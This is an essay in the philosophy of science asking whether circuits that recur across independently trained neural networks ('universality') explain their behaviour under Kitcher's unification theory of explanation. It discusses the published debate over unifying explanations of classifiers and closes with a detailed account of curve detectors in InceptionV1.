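# Whether the recurrence of circuits across neural networks explains their behaviour: universality and Kitcher's unification theory

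## Circuits, universality and Kitcher's theory of explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chooses. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the program does well on a set of examples. The people who train a network therefore don't know what it has learned, even though they know how it was trained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining what the parts of a trained network do. They sometimes find what looks like the same mechanism in several networks that were trained independently. The hypothesis that this is the normal case is called universality.

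Whether such recurrence explains anything depends partly on what an explanation is. Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) defends a well-developed answer from the philosophy of science, that to explain is to unify. On this view, a science explains by deriving many facts from a few strict patterns of argument, which it uses repeatedly. A mechanism that recurred across many networks seems a promising basis for such a pattern. Checking whether it is one requires some vocabulary from both interpretability research and the philosophy of science.

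### Networks, features and circuits

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that determine a training run: the architecture, which is how the network's simple operations fit together; the data; the task, which is a numerical score of how well the network does on the data; and the learning rule, which includes the random initial weights. A random-number generator supplies those weights, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Two runs of the same set-up with different seeds differ only in this randomness. If a laboratory trains the same image classifier twice on the same photographs with different seeds, the two networks may label pictures equally well, but there is no particular reason for the twelfth neuron in a given layer to do the same job in both.

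A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network represents, such as a curve at a given angle. That part may be a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, but it is often a combination of neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Current definitions require causation as well as correlation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, a feature must predict the presence of the concept it stands for and be causally relevant to it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the behaviour that goes with the concept.

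A circuit is a small set of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied closely, has a neuron in one of its middle layers that detects cars. This neuron takes input from window and wheel features in earlier layers, and the weights are set so that it is excited by windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Together these features, the neuron and the connections between them form a circuit, and a reader who knows what the earlier features stand for can tell from the weights how the neuron detects a car.

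Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture called the transformer. One of its components, the attention head, copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Suppose a model has read the sequence A B C A B and must predict what comes next. A head that copies whatever followed the first B gives the answer C.

To test whether the head does this, a researcher can ablate it, by removing it or overwriting its output with something uninformative, and check whether the model still predicts C. If performance falls, the head was necessary. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher overwrites everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

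### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed universality as the last of three claims about neural networks. The claims were that features are the networks' fundamental unit, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study and understand, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They modelled these on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

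They called all three claims speculative, but universality had by far the least support. They gave seven separate arguments that curve detectors exist in one network, whereas their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was a couple of low-level visual features they had noticed in several image networks. They also described what proper evidence would require. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but this is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated despite being different features. Researchers would have to characterise a feature carefully, show that the same feature forms in many networks, do this for several layers, and then show that the same structure of weights connects those features in each network. Most of the work since has attempted some part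 of this.

In their view, the kind of science interpretability can be depends on how far the claim is true. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models, study each afresh, and hope that the models stop changing every year. They compared this second case to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles, where it is not obvious that anyone would study cells in general. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and others do not, and they did not think that the failure of universality would make the study of circuits pointless.

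Later writers have split the claim in two. Barez and colleagues define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even where networks encode them differently. Strong universality adds that the internal representations converge on a common form. Barez and colleagues conclude that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version, while the strong version has less support and rests mostly on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. The distinction matters for explanation because, under weak universality, an account of one network's algorithm might carry over to another, but an account of which neurons do what would not.

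### Friedman's brute facts

Philosophers had long thought of explanations as arguments. In the model that Carl Hempel developed from 1948 onwards, explaining a fact means deducing it from premises that include at least one law of nature. But some deductions of this form explain nothing. For example, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, the position of the sun and the same laws, but this deduction does not explain why the pole is that tall.

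Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, looked for the source of understanding in the whole body of accepted science rather than in a single argument. His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists can deduce from it the Boyle–Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If the theory did only that, Friedman argued, it would merely replace one brute fact with another. But the same premises also yield Graham's law of diffusion and the heat capacities of gases. Physicists therefore have to accept only one fact without explanation, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, instead of three independent ones. For Friedman, understanding grows as the number of such unexplained facts shrinks.

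This requires a way of counting facts, and counting facts is awkward. Nothing in logic stops someone from joining four laws with the word "and" and calling the result one law. Friedman's remedy was the notion of independent acceptability: one sentence is acceptable independently of another if there can be sufficient grounds for the one that are not also sufficient grounds for the other. A conjunction of four unrelated laws splits into four parts, each of which a scientist could accept without having grounds for the whole, so it counts as at least four. Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept, and let K-card(Δ) be the smallest number of unsplittable sentences that together are equivalent to a set of laws Δ. A law S then *reduces* Δ when

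K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ),

that is, when adding S makes it possible to state everything in fewer independent sentences. S explains another law if that law is among the independently acceptable consequences of S, and S reduces the set of those consequences. (Friedman loosened this a little, so that tacking an irrelevant law on to S would not destroy its power to explain.) He conceded that he had nothing very illuminating to add on what independent acceptability consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* records that Kitcher showed in 1976 that the scheme had technical faults, and that later work on unification has mostly followed Kitcher's own version.

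### Kitcher's patterns

That version first appeared in *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981), which took up an idea that Hempel's school had sometimes hinted at but never made official. The 1989 text contains the full apparatus. Kitcher agreed with Friedman that science economises, but held that it does so by finding common patterns in situations that had seemed different. His main change was therefore to count ways of deriving facts, where Friedman had counted the facts left underived.

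Kitcher's definitions start from a sentence of genetics: "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia." An allele is a variant of a gene, and an organism homozygous for it has two copies. Replacing some of the sentence's non-logical words with dummy letters gives a *schematic sentence*, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". *Filling instructions* are directions for replacing the dummy letters, in this case A with the name of an allele and P with the name of a bodily trait.

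A sequence of schematic sentences is a schematic argument. The sickle-cell sentence can serve as the opening line of a very short one, simpler than any in Kitcher's text:

1. Organisms homozygous for A develop P.
2. x is homozygous for A.
3. x develops P.

A *classification* records each line's role in the argument. Here lines 1 and 2 are premises, and line 3 follows from them by ordinary logic. The schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification together make up an *argument pattern*. A derivation is an instance of the pattern if it has the same number of lines, each line comes from the corresponding schematic line by the filling instructions, and each line has the role that the classification assigns to it. Filling the blanks with the sickling allele and a patient's name gives a derivation of that patient's anaemia. The allele for cystic fibrosis and another patient's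 name give a derivation of that patient's cystic fibrosis by the same reasoning.

A pattern is more *stringent* the harder it is for an argument to be an instance of it. The pattern above is moderately stringent, since every instance has to concern alleles and traits as well as having the right logical form. If the blanks could take any words, only the form "all F are G, x is F, so x is G" would remain, which also fits a notorious argument from the literature on explanation: all salt under a magician's spell dissolves in water, this salt is under a spell, so it dissolves. With no blanks left, the pattern would have exactly one instance and would no longer be a pattern in any useful sense. Kitcher offered no general measure of stringency. He compared only patterns that differ either in their classification or in their vocabulary, and left aside cases where one pattern is stricter in classification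 but looser in vocabulary.

For the remaining definitions, let K now be everything that a scientific community accepts at a given time. A *systematization* of K is any set of derivations that gets some members of K from others, and it is acceptable if every step is valid and every premise belongs to K. A *generating set* for it is a set of patterns such that each derivation is an instance of at least one of them. Kitcher required generating sets to be *complete*, meaning that if a pattern is in the set, every acceptable derivation that fits it must be in the systematization. He wanted to rule out the selective use of patterns. Suppose someone explains the path of Mars with a pattern and agrees that the same pattern gives an acceptable derivation of the path of Venus, but refuses to count the second derivation as an explanation. Kitcher thought that such a person's views were incoherent. Completeness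 will matter for neural networks because an interpretability researcher who accepts it cannot apply a pattern to the one model where it gives a pleasing result and ignore the others that it fits.

An acceptable systematization usually has several complete generating sets, and the best of these is its basis. The community's *explanatory store*, E(K), is the systematization whose basis has the greatest *unifying power*. Unifying power rises with the number of conclusions that the derivations reach and with the stringency of the patterns, and it falls with the number of patterns. A derivation explains its conclusion by belonging to the store, so nobody can judge an explanation in isolation.

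There is no formula for trading these factors off. Kitcher accepted that for some possible bodies of belief there may be no fact about which systematization is best, but he maintained that the rough criteria are enough for the actual sciences, past and present. The flagpole example shows how he meant them to work. Scientists already use a pattern that derives the dimensions of things such as poles, mountains, stars and organisms from how they originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would raise the number of patterns and yield no new conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with the second would keep the number the same but lose many conclusions, since plenty of objects cast no suitable shadow. Both changes make the systematization worse, which is clear without an exact weighting of the factors. Critics deny that the method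 handles every such case, and the lack of a formula is more troublesome when improving one factor worsens another.

The store at a given time also determines only what that community may *accept* as an explanation. For Kitcher, a *correct* explanation is one that would remain in the store in the long run, as scientists went on revising their beliefs by rational principles. In a field as young as interpretability, accepted and correct explanations presumably differ a lot.

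### Three questions about networks, and two kinds of derivation

People can use the same words to ask for different explanations. Kitcher adopted the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's idea that "why P?" is short for "why P rather than something else?" In the stock example, a priest asks Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs at all.

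Questions about neural networks invite the same confusion. Imagine a hundred language models from a hundred seeds, all of which continue A B C A B with C, and all of which appear to do it with the same circuit. There are at least three things to ask:

- *The single-model question.* Why does this model answer C, rather than something else?
- *The many-models question.* Why do all hundred answer C, rather than only some of them?
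- *The shared-mechanism question.* Why did all hundred arrive at this circuit, rather than at a variety of circuits that would have done the job as well?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between asking why a model did something on a given input and asking why it developed the behaviour. They consider the first question useful to companies but scientifically limited. The shared-mechanism question belongs with the second. It is narrower than their developmental question, though, because many models could develop the same behaviour for the same reason and still carry it out in different ways.

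Two kinds of argument can serve as answers. A *circuit derivation* runs from the presence of a circuit in a network to the network's behaviour. Set out in Kitcher's manner, it might go like this:

1. Network N contains circuit C.
2. C turns inputs of kind I into outputs of kind B, unless other parts of the network interfere.
3. In N, other parts of the network do not interfere on inputs of kind I.
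4. N gives outputs of kind B on inputs of kind I.

The first three lines are premises. The filling instructions require the name of a trained network and descriptions of a circuit, a class of inputs and a class of outputs. Ablation is the main way to test the premises. Running the circuit on its own helps test line 2, and removing it shows whether the network has another route to the same output. If circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, line 3 will seldom be true as written, so the derivation can usually support only a weaker conclusion, about most inputs or about an average.

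A *training derivation* runs from a network's architecture, data and training procedure to the presence of the circuit:

1. Network N has architecture A, and its makers trained it on data D for task T with learning rule L.
2. Training with A, D, T and L produces circuit C from nearly every random start.
3. N very probably contains C.

Line 1 is easy to establish, at least for those who trained the network. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Line 2 is harder. A researcher can support it by training networks from many seeds and counting how often the circuit appears, but it is unclear whether line 2 explains anything if it rests on counting alone. A theory of learning might one day entail it. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is on its way, but they describe the work so far as dealing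 mainly with coarse aggregate statistics, which is still some way from predicting a particular circuit. Circuit derivations are easier to find, but Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single moment of its training, and describes what the model computes without explaining why those computations developed.

The two kinds of derivation can be joined, because the conclusion of one is nearly the same as the first premise of the other. Derivations in genetics can be joined in the same way. In the pattern that Kitcher reconstructs from Mendel's work, the link between a combination of alleles and a trait is a premise. In the later pattern, which he names after Watson and Crick, biologists derive this link from the DNA sequence, the proteins it codes for and the development of the organism. Sickle-cell anaemia is one of the few traits for which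 they can come close to giving the whole derivation; for most, too little is known about cells and embryos. The older pattern still explained the distribution of traits in families. A circuit derivation may likewise explain what a network does while the origin of the circuit remains unknown, but it does not help answer the shared-mechanism question.

Confusing the two has misled researchers before. Some neurons in image networks respond only to a single class of object, and studying them once seemed a promising way to understand how the networks work. Biderman and colleagues recount that these neurons turned out to harm performance, and that later research found they were left over from an early stage of training. An account of training explains why such neurons are there, but no good derivation of the network's success from its circuits could use them as a premise.

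Biology also suggests a way to answer the shared-mechanism question. Kitcher finds a pattern in Darwin for answering questions of the form "why do these two groups share a property?" It derives the shared property from a common ancestor that had it and from its stability down both lines of descent. That pattern would suit two chatbots adapted from one model, but not two networks trained from different seeds, which share a set of conditions but no ancestor. Kitcher notes that biologists sometimes answer the same question with parallel or convergent evolution instead, and a training derivation is closer to that.

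In Kitcher's terms, a circuit shared by all hundred models helps answer the many-models question because one entry for C in the circuit derivation serves for all of them, so one stringent pattern yields a hundred conclusions. If each model has its own circuit, researchers have two poor options. They can write a hundred patterns, one per model, or keep a single pattern and let C stand for any set of components that produces the behaviour. The single pattern would then fit every network that behaves this way and have almost no stringency. Researchers can also choose a level of detail for C between these extremes. As Biderman and colleagues put it, anyone who studies a mechanism across seeds implicitly treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. The filling instructions for C must specify what is being treated as noise.

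## The dispute over whether neural networks can have unifying explanations

Philosophers disagree about whether Kitcher's theory allows any explanation of what a neural network does. The main exchange ran from 2020 to 2022 in *Philosophy & Technology*, and its running example was a medical image classifier. The participants did not discuss circuits, but a circuit that recurred across networks would bear directly on their central disagreement.

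### Four accounts of explanation and one classifier

Many people who write about medical AI hold that accuracy trades off against explainability, so a hospital that wants the most accurate network must accept one that nobody can explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, replied that this view confuses explanation with understanding. They argued that four standard accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science all apply to neural networks, however complex.

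Their example was a network that estimates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. It uses a standard 18-layer design called ResNet-18, and in a clinical trial its assessments matched those of experts 90 per cent of the time across four categories of density. Suppose it labels an image "dense". On Hempel's deductive account, someone can explain the label by listing every weight in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The label then follows by arithmetic. On Hempel's statistical account, which covers cases where the premises only make the conclusion probable, facts about the training procedure and images explain why the network's labels are usually accurate. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account requires a description of the causal processes and interactions that led to the label,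 which here are the signals passing between the network's nodes. The "new mechanists" require much the same thing, described in terms of parts and their activities.

Erasmus and colleagues then argued that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, a claim they called the *indefeasibility thesis*. If someone replaces one law in a deduction with ten narrower laws that jointly entail it, the argument becomes harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. In a statistical explanation, extra facts may raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but the inference is of the same kind. They held that complexity instead reduces understanding, and they saw interpretability methods as ways of turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. They accepted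 that many bad explanations still count as explanations under their thesis.

The deductive explanation of the label resembles a circuit derivation that treats the entire network as the circuit. The statistical explanation starts from the same facts as a training derivation, but it derives only the network's accuracy and does not identify the mechanism that produces it.

### Prasetya's objection

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), accepted all of this for the four accounts but pointed out a fifth, Kitcher's. He argued that complexity matters in two ways on this account. A set of argument patterns explains more if it covers more kinds of phenomena, and less if it needs more kinds of premises. He concluded that the indefeasibility thesis is false for unifying explanations.

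He tested the breast-tissue classifier against Kitcher's criteria by treating a single run of it, from pixels to label, as a derivation. The derivation did well on stringency, since the blanks in its opening lines can take only numbers that stand for pixels. It did badly on range, because the classifier handles only breast tissue. Its worst failing was the number of premises, because every weight is a separate premise and a network with 17 convolutional layers has a huge number of weights. He dismissed joining them all into one enormous sentence as gerrymandering, the same trick that had troubled Friedman. He concluded that AI systems in general do not have unifying explanations, but said his verdict would change if the weights could be derived from some smaller set of principles.

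The complaint about premises does not fit Kitcher's theory very well. He considered a trade-off between the number of premises and the number of conclusions, and thought something like it was right, but the version he adopted counts patterns of derivation rather than premises. Suppose the weights are blanks, and the filling instructions say to replace each one with the corresponding weight of some ResNet-18 network. The result is a single, very long pattern that yields the output of any network of that design for any image. It is also stringent, since the architecture fixes every step of the arithmetic. Newtonian mechanics, which was Prasetya's model of a unifying theory, is similar. Deriving the motions of a million stars requires the mass, position and velocity of each, and nobody thinks this makes the theory less unified.

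The philosopher Freeborn instead takes the objection to be that each derivation applies to essentially one trained model, so explaining networks may require a new pattern for every model. This is a better objection, but it holds only if the pattern includes the weights as fixed numbers.

A third version seems stronger than the other two. The long pattern derives a network's outputs one input at a time, so someone who asks why the classifier tends to call a certain kind of tissue dense, or why a language model continues repeated sequences, would get many separate calculations. Kitcher illustrates the same difficulty with the sex ratio at birth in a large city, where about 1.04 boys are born for every girl over a century. The explanation doesn't need the full causal history of every conception and pregnancy. Selection favours equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and more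 boys than girls die before reaching it. Kitcher left open whether reciting the causal detail should count as an explanation at all. Explaining a network's general behaviour by calculating through every weight is roughly like explaining the sex ratio by reciting the full history of the births. A circuit derivation at least has the right kind of conclusion, because it covers a whole class of inputs.

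### The reply: weaker explanations and shared methods

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, gave two answers. They first granted that a long description of a network can make a set of argument patterns more complex without yielding many new conclusions, and that in some cases it will explain only that network's outputs. A derivation that uses such a description may then fall outside the explanatory store, E(K), and belong to a less unifying set. But they argued that this set still unifies the community's beliefs to a degree, so its members are still explanations, though they advance understanding less.

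This is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's text, in which a derivation counts as an acceptable explanation only if it belongs to E(K). If second-best derivations also counted, the length of a flagpole's shadow would explain the flagpole's height. Erasmus and Brunet also relied on Kitcher's remark that, in a certain sense, all explanation is deductive. But that remark makes deduction necessary for explanation, and they needed it to be sufficient.

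They could have reached much the same conclusion with a safer argument. Kitcher ranks whole systematizations, so the best one can include a pattern that covers a single network, as long as that pattern yields conclusions that no other pattern supplies and that justify adding it. The label this particular classifier will give to a particular image can't be derived from physics and medicine, so throwing out the classifier's own derivation would lose those conclusions. The same point counts against Prasetya, who asked whether one classifier's patterns were few enough and broad enough by themselves, as if the classifier were a rival to Newton's theory. Kitcher sets no such threshold. It is less clear what happens when thousands of networks each need their own pattern, because he did not say how to weigh extra patterns against extra conclusions.

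Erasmus and Brunet's second answer was that unification belongs to theories, so critics should look at AI research as a whole. They wrote that the field's methods already provide some unification, because researchers apply the same method to many networks, even though there may be no Newton or Darwin of AI yet. One example was gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction most reduces the error. Others were the ResNet-18 design, which is used for many image tasks, and approximating a network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that a person can follow. In their view, such methods can be interpreted as argument patterns.

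Some shared methods can provide unifying explanations, but a shared method is not always a shared argument pattern. A researcher who approximates networks with decision trees obtains a different tree for each network. The derivation would be that network N nearly always agrees with tree T, and T labels this image dense, so N very probably labels it dense. T can be any tree, so the pattern fits every network that some tree approximates and has very little stringency. The tree may also reach its labels through steps that the network never performs. Ablation, too, is a shared method rather than a shared argument pattern. It helps researchers establish the premises of circuit derivations, whatever circuits they find. Similarly, biologists can sequence the DNA of oaks and bacteria with the same machines, but this would do little to unify biology if every species made proteins from its DNA in a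 different way.

Gradient descent has a better claim to being part of a unifying explanation, because it helped produce the network and can appear as the learning rule in the first line of a training derivation. But it entails very little without the derivation's other premises, since nearly all modern networks are trained by some form of it, whatever they have learned. Erasmus and Brunet were right to look beyond a single network for unification, but several of their examples are shared tools for finding premises.

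### Whether a shared circuit answers the objection better

Prasetya allowed that neural networks could have unifying explanations if their weights could be derived from a small set of principles. The weights can't be derived from a shared circuit, because two networks trained from different random seeds can have the same circuit with quite different weights. But the weights mattered to him because they were premises, and a circuit derivation replaces them with a description of the circuit. Researchers still have to examine or intervene on each network to find out whether it has the circuit, but what they find is evidence for a premise and does not lengthen the argument.

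An argument pattern based on a shared circuit covers every network that has the circuit, and its conclusions are about kinds of input rather than single inputs. It therefore answers the objections that explaining networks takes too many premises, that every model needs its own pattern, and that calculating behaviour weight by weight is piecemeal. A shared method of analysis answers these objections only if the networks turn out to be alike when researchers apply it.

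Prasetya's complaint about range still holds. Attributing the same behaviour to a hundred networks adds a hundred conclusions to what Kitcher calls the conclusion set, which he measures only by its size. But these conclusions cover much less varied phenomena than the planets, projectiles and tides that Prasetya gave as examples of Newton's range. A circuit that produced several different behaviours would come closer to that range. Circuits also seldom account for all of a behaviour, so anyone who wants the exact outputs has to go back to the weights.

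### Freeborn's conditionality thesis

A shared circuit can help only if networks contain reasonably compact circuits. Freeborn (2026) objects in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that both sides of the exchange wrote as if the answer had to be the same for all networks. He contrasts a student who has memorised a long list of sums with one who has grasped the rule for addition. He calls a network fragmented if it handles different regions of its inputs with separate, largely unrelated components, and unified if one simple structure governs the whole domain.

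Fragmentation is the default, he argues, for three reasons:

- *Availability.* A large network can fit its training data in a great many ways, most of which need no common structure. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks learned completely random labels without error, although the same architecture generalised well when the labels were real.
- *Discoverability.* Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it tends to find local fixes before it finds a general rule. An image network may learn to go by texture or background, for example, because these happen to predict the right label in the training set.
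- *Stability.* Once the network gets its training examples right, the error provides little or no pressure to reorganise. A patchwork that gives the correct answers scores as well as a unified solution.

His *conditionality thesis* is that unified solutions generally appear only where something counteracts these tendencies. The two conditions he identifies are a sustained pressure towards simplicity and a domain with a simple regularity that the architecture can represent. Both were present in his main example, a small transformer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. It first memorised its training examples and later computed every answer by one procedure. The pressure came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that continues to act after the training answers are all correct. He contrasts this case with large language models doing ordinary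 arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that such models rely on a "bag of heuristics", which includes neurons that respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

The contrast is suggestive, but the small transformer and the language models differ in size, data, training task and how they represent numbers, so it does not establish which condition was responsible. Freeborn suspects that number representation matters too, because language models often split a number into pieces. This can hardly explain the whole contrast, since he notes in his longer treatment of the subject, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), that Nikankin and colleagues kept to numbers small enough for each model to represent whole. Networks with physical symmetries or conservation laws built into their design give his thesis some further support. They have less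 room for patchwork, and he reports that they seem to find unified solutions more readily. He presents the thesis as a tendency with exceptions, and allows that there may be more than two enabling conditions.

If he is right, making networks larger will not by itself produce unified ones, and compact circuits should appear mainly in special circumstances. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a whole language model with a few circuits, but it is less clearly a problem for universality.

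### Unity inside a network and unity across networks

Freeborn acknowledges that his analogy with Kitcher is inexact, because a network does not derive conclusions from a body of accepted beliefs. Another difference is that Freeborn's thesis concerns how economically one network handles its domain, whereas Kitcher's theory, applied to networks, concerns how economically scientists can derive facts about all of them.

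Whether each network is unified internally is a separate question from whether the networks are alike, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hundred networks perform a task with ten kinds of input. There are then a thousand facts to derive, each stating that a certain network handles a certain kind of input correctly. If each network uses a single circuit for all ten kinds, but no two networks use the same circuit, researchers need a hundred patterns, one for each circuit. If each network instead uses ten unrelated heuristics, but all the networks use the same ten, researchers need only ten patterns. By Kitcher's count, the second set of networks is easier to unify, even though each network in it is less unified internally. One pattern is enough only if all the networks use the same single circuit, and a thousand are needed if each network uses ten unrelated heuristics that no other network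 shares.

Neither kind of unity guarantees the other. A very regular domain may permit several simple procedures, and networks trained from different seeds may learn different ones. Conversely, one of Freeborn's reasons for expecting fragmentation is also a reason to expect the fragments to recur. If gradient descent reliably finds the easiest cues in the data, then networks trained on the same data should often find the same cues. But the availability of many possible patchworks makes it more likely that networks with different random starts will learn different ones. Researchers have to find out case by case which tendency is stronger, and evidence that one network is fragmented does not show whether its fragments recur in others.

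Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis to describe the fragmented case. A theory is monstrous if it merely joins independent claims, so that evidence for one lends no support to the others. A network that has memorised its examples is monstrous in something like this sense, because its success on one example gives no reason to expect success on the next. One can likewise ask of a collection of networks whether finding a circuit in one gives any reason to expect it in the others.

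### A formula for unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a way to measure this sort of connection numerically. *Evaluating Explanations* sets out their *Explanatory Virtues Framework*, a list of properties that make one explanation of a neural network better than another. They drew these properties, which include simplicity, accuracy, falsifiability and unification, from several traditions in the philosophy of science and defined most of them mathematically. They then used the list to grade four families of interpretability methods.

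Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded circuit analysis well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers study individual circuits and pay little attention to how they relate to one another. If circuits for two related tasks share components, the usual methods do not count this in an explanation's favour, and there are often no general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain. Under the paper's grading rules, a method gets the lowest mark for unification if it does not favour a single account over several separate ones. The poor grade is therefore a criticism of what circuit researchers look for, not evidence that circuits fail to recur. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the results on recurrence so far as mixed. They also want explanations whose parts recur across different tasks within one model, which would partly answer Prasetya's complaint about range.

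Their definition of unification compares two probabilities. Let E be an explanation and x₁, …, xₙ a set of observations. Then

Unif(E) = 𝔼 [ log ( P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ) ].

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together under E. The denominator is the probability they would have together if they were independent but each kept its own probability. 𝔼 is the average over the observations expected if E were true. Using base-2 logarithms gives the result in bits. Information theorists call this quantity total correlation, and it is zero when the observations are independent.

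Now let each observation record whether one of n models contains a certain circuit, and let E₁ state that either all the models have it or all of them lack it, at even odds. Only two outcomes are possible, and each has a joint probability of 1/2. Each model considered alone also has a probability of 1/2 of having the circuit, and the same of lacking it, so the bottom of the fraction is (1/2)ⁿ. Hence

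Unif(E₁) = log₂ ( (1/2) / (1/2)ⁿ ) = log₂ 2ⁿ⁻¹ = n − 1 bits.

For a hundred models that is 99 bits. Let E₂ state that every model certainly has the circuit. All the probabilities are then 1, and

Unif(E₂) = log₂ (1 / 1) = 0 bits.

The strongest possible statement of universality scores zero. So does the hypothesis that a separate coin toss decides whether each model has the circuit, which is about as far from universality as a hypothesis can get. The score can also fall as researchers learn more. Someone who accepts E₁ and finds the circuit in the first model can conclude that all the others have it. Adding this finding to E₁ gives E₂, which scores 99 bits less.

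The mathematics is correct. The formula measures how much an observation of one model would reveal about the rest, and under E₂ it would reveal nothing new. This measure is close to the connection that Votsis's monstrous theories lack, and it matters to a laboratory that can study only one model closely and wants to apply the results to others. But it is very different from unification in Kitcher's sense. His derivations are deductive, so once an explanation includes all their premises, every conclusion has a probability of 1 and the score is zero, however many patterns the store needs. E₁ scores 99 bits without deriving anything or explaining what the circuit does or why the models agree. The formula also has no term for the number of patterns or their stringency.

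The framework as a whole does not rank E₁ above E₂. E₂ scores higher on *precision*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for how sharply an explanation narrows down what to expect, with 0 bits against −1 for E₁. The property on their list closest to Kitcher's count of patterns is probably simplicity. One of their measures of it is *conciseness*, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. A hundred separate accounts of a hundred networks would usually take far more bits than a single account that covers them all.

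## Curve detectors in image networks

When Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020, they had two examples of features that seemed to recur. The more familiar was the curve detector, a neuron in an image network that responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular angle. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are probably that network's best-understood neurons. Much less is known about curve detectors in other networks.

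### What the neurons respond to

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b. Each fires most strongly for a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at its preferred angle, and less as the curve turns away from that angle. As one detector stops firing, the next one starts, so the ten together cover most of the circle. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on how strongly they fire.

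Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested this description in several ways. They used feature visualisation, which generates images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and got curves every time, even when they adjusted the procedure to favour variety. They also drew artificial curves at various angles and radii. The best of these drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary photographs. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which appeared mainly when one side lay along the preferred curve. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations.

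For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. Almost all the images that activated the neuron strongly showed curves, but it fires in about 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of its total activation.

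The team put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised what had excited the neuron, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But this check is partly circular. The visualisation shows the patterns that the responsible neurons in the preceding layer normally respond to, and many of those neurons are themselves curve detectors, so it would show a curve even if they had fired by mistake.

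### How the circuit builds a curve

A curve is roughly a chain of short lines whose angle changes steadily. InceptionV1 detects edges in its first layers, then lines and small, crude curves. The detectors in mixed3b combine these early line and curve detectors.

A neuron in mixed3b takes its input from a five-by-five grid of positions in the layer before. For curve detector k, the calculation is approximately

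z_k = b_k + Σ_j Σ_p W_{j→k}(p) · a_j(p).

Here a_j(p) is the output of early detector j at grid position p, W_{j→k}(p) is the weight from there to detector k, and b_k is a constant. The neuron outputs z_k if this is positive and zero otherwise. (InceptionV1 actually does this in two steps with another cut-off at zero in between, which Olah and colleagues ignored when they multiplied the weights together.)

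Suppose k detects a large arch, shaped like ∩. The weights from the early detector for small arches are positive at the grid positions along the large arch and zero or slightly negative elsewhere, so each small arch along that path raises z_k. The weights from an early detector for a slightly tilted arch are often larger on the side of the large arch where the tilted arch fits better. The weights from the early detector for the opposite shape, ∪, are negative all along the large arch.

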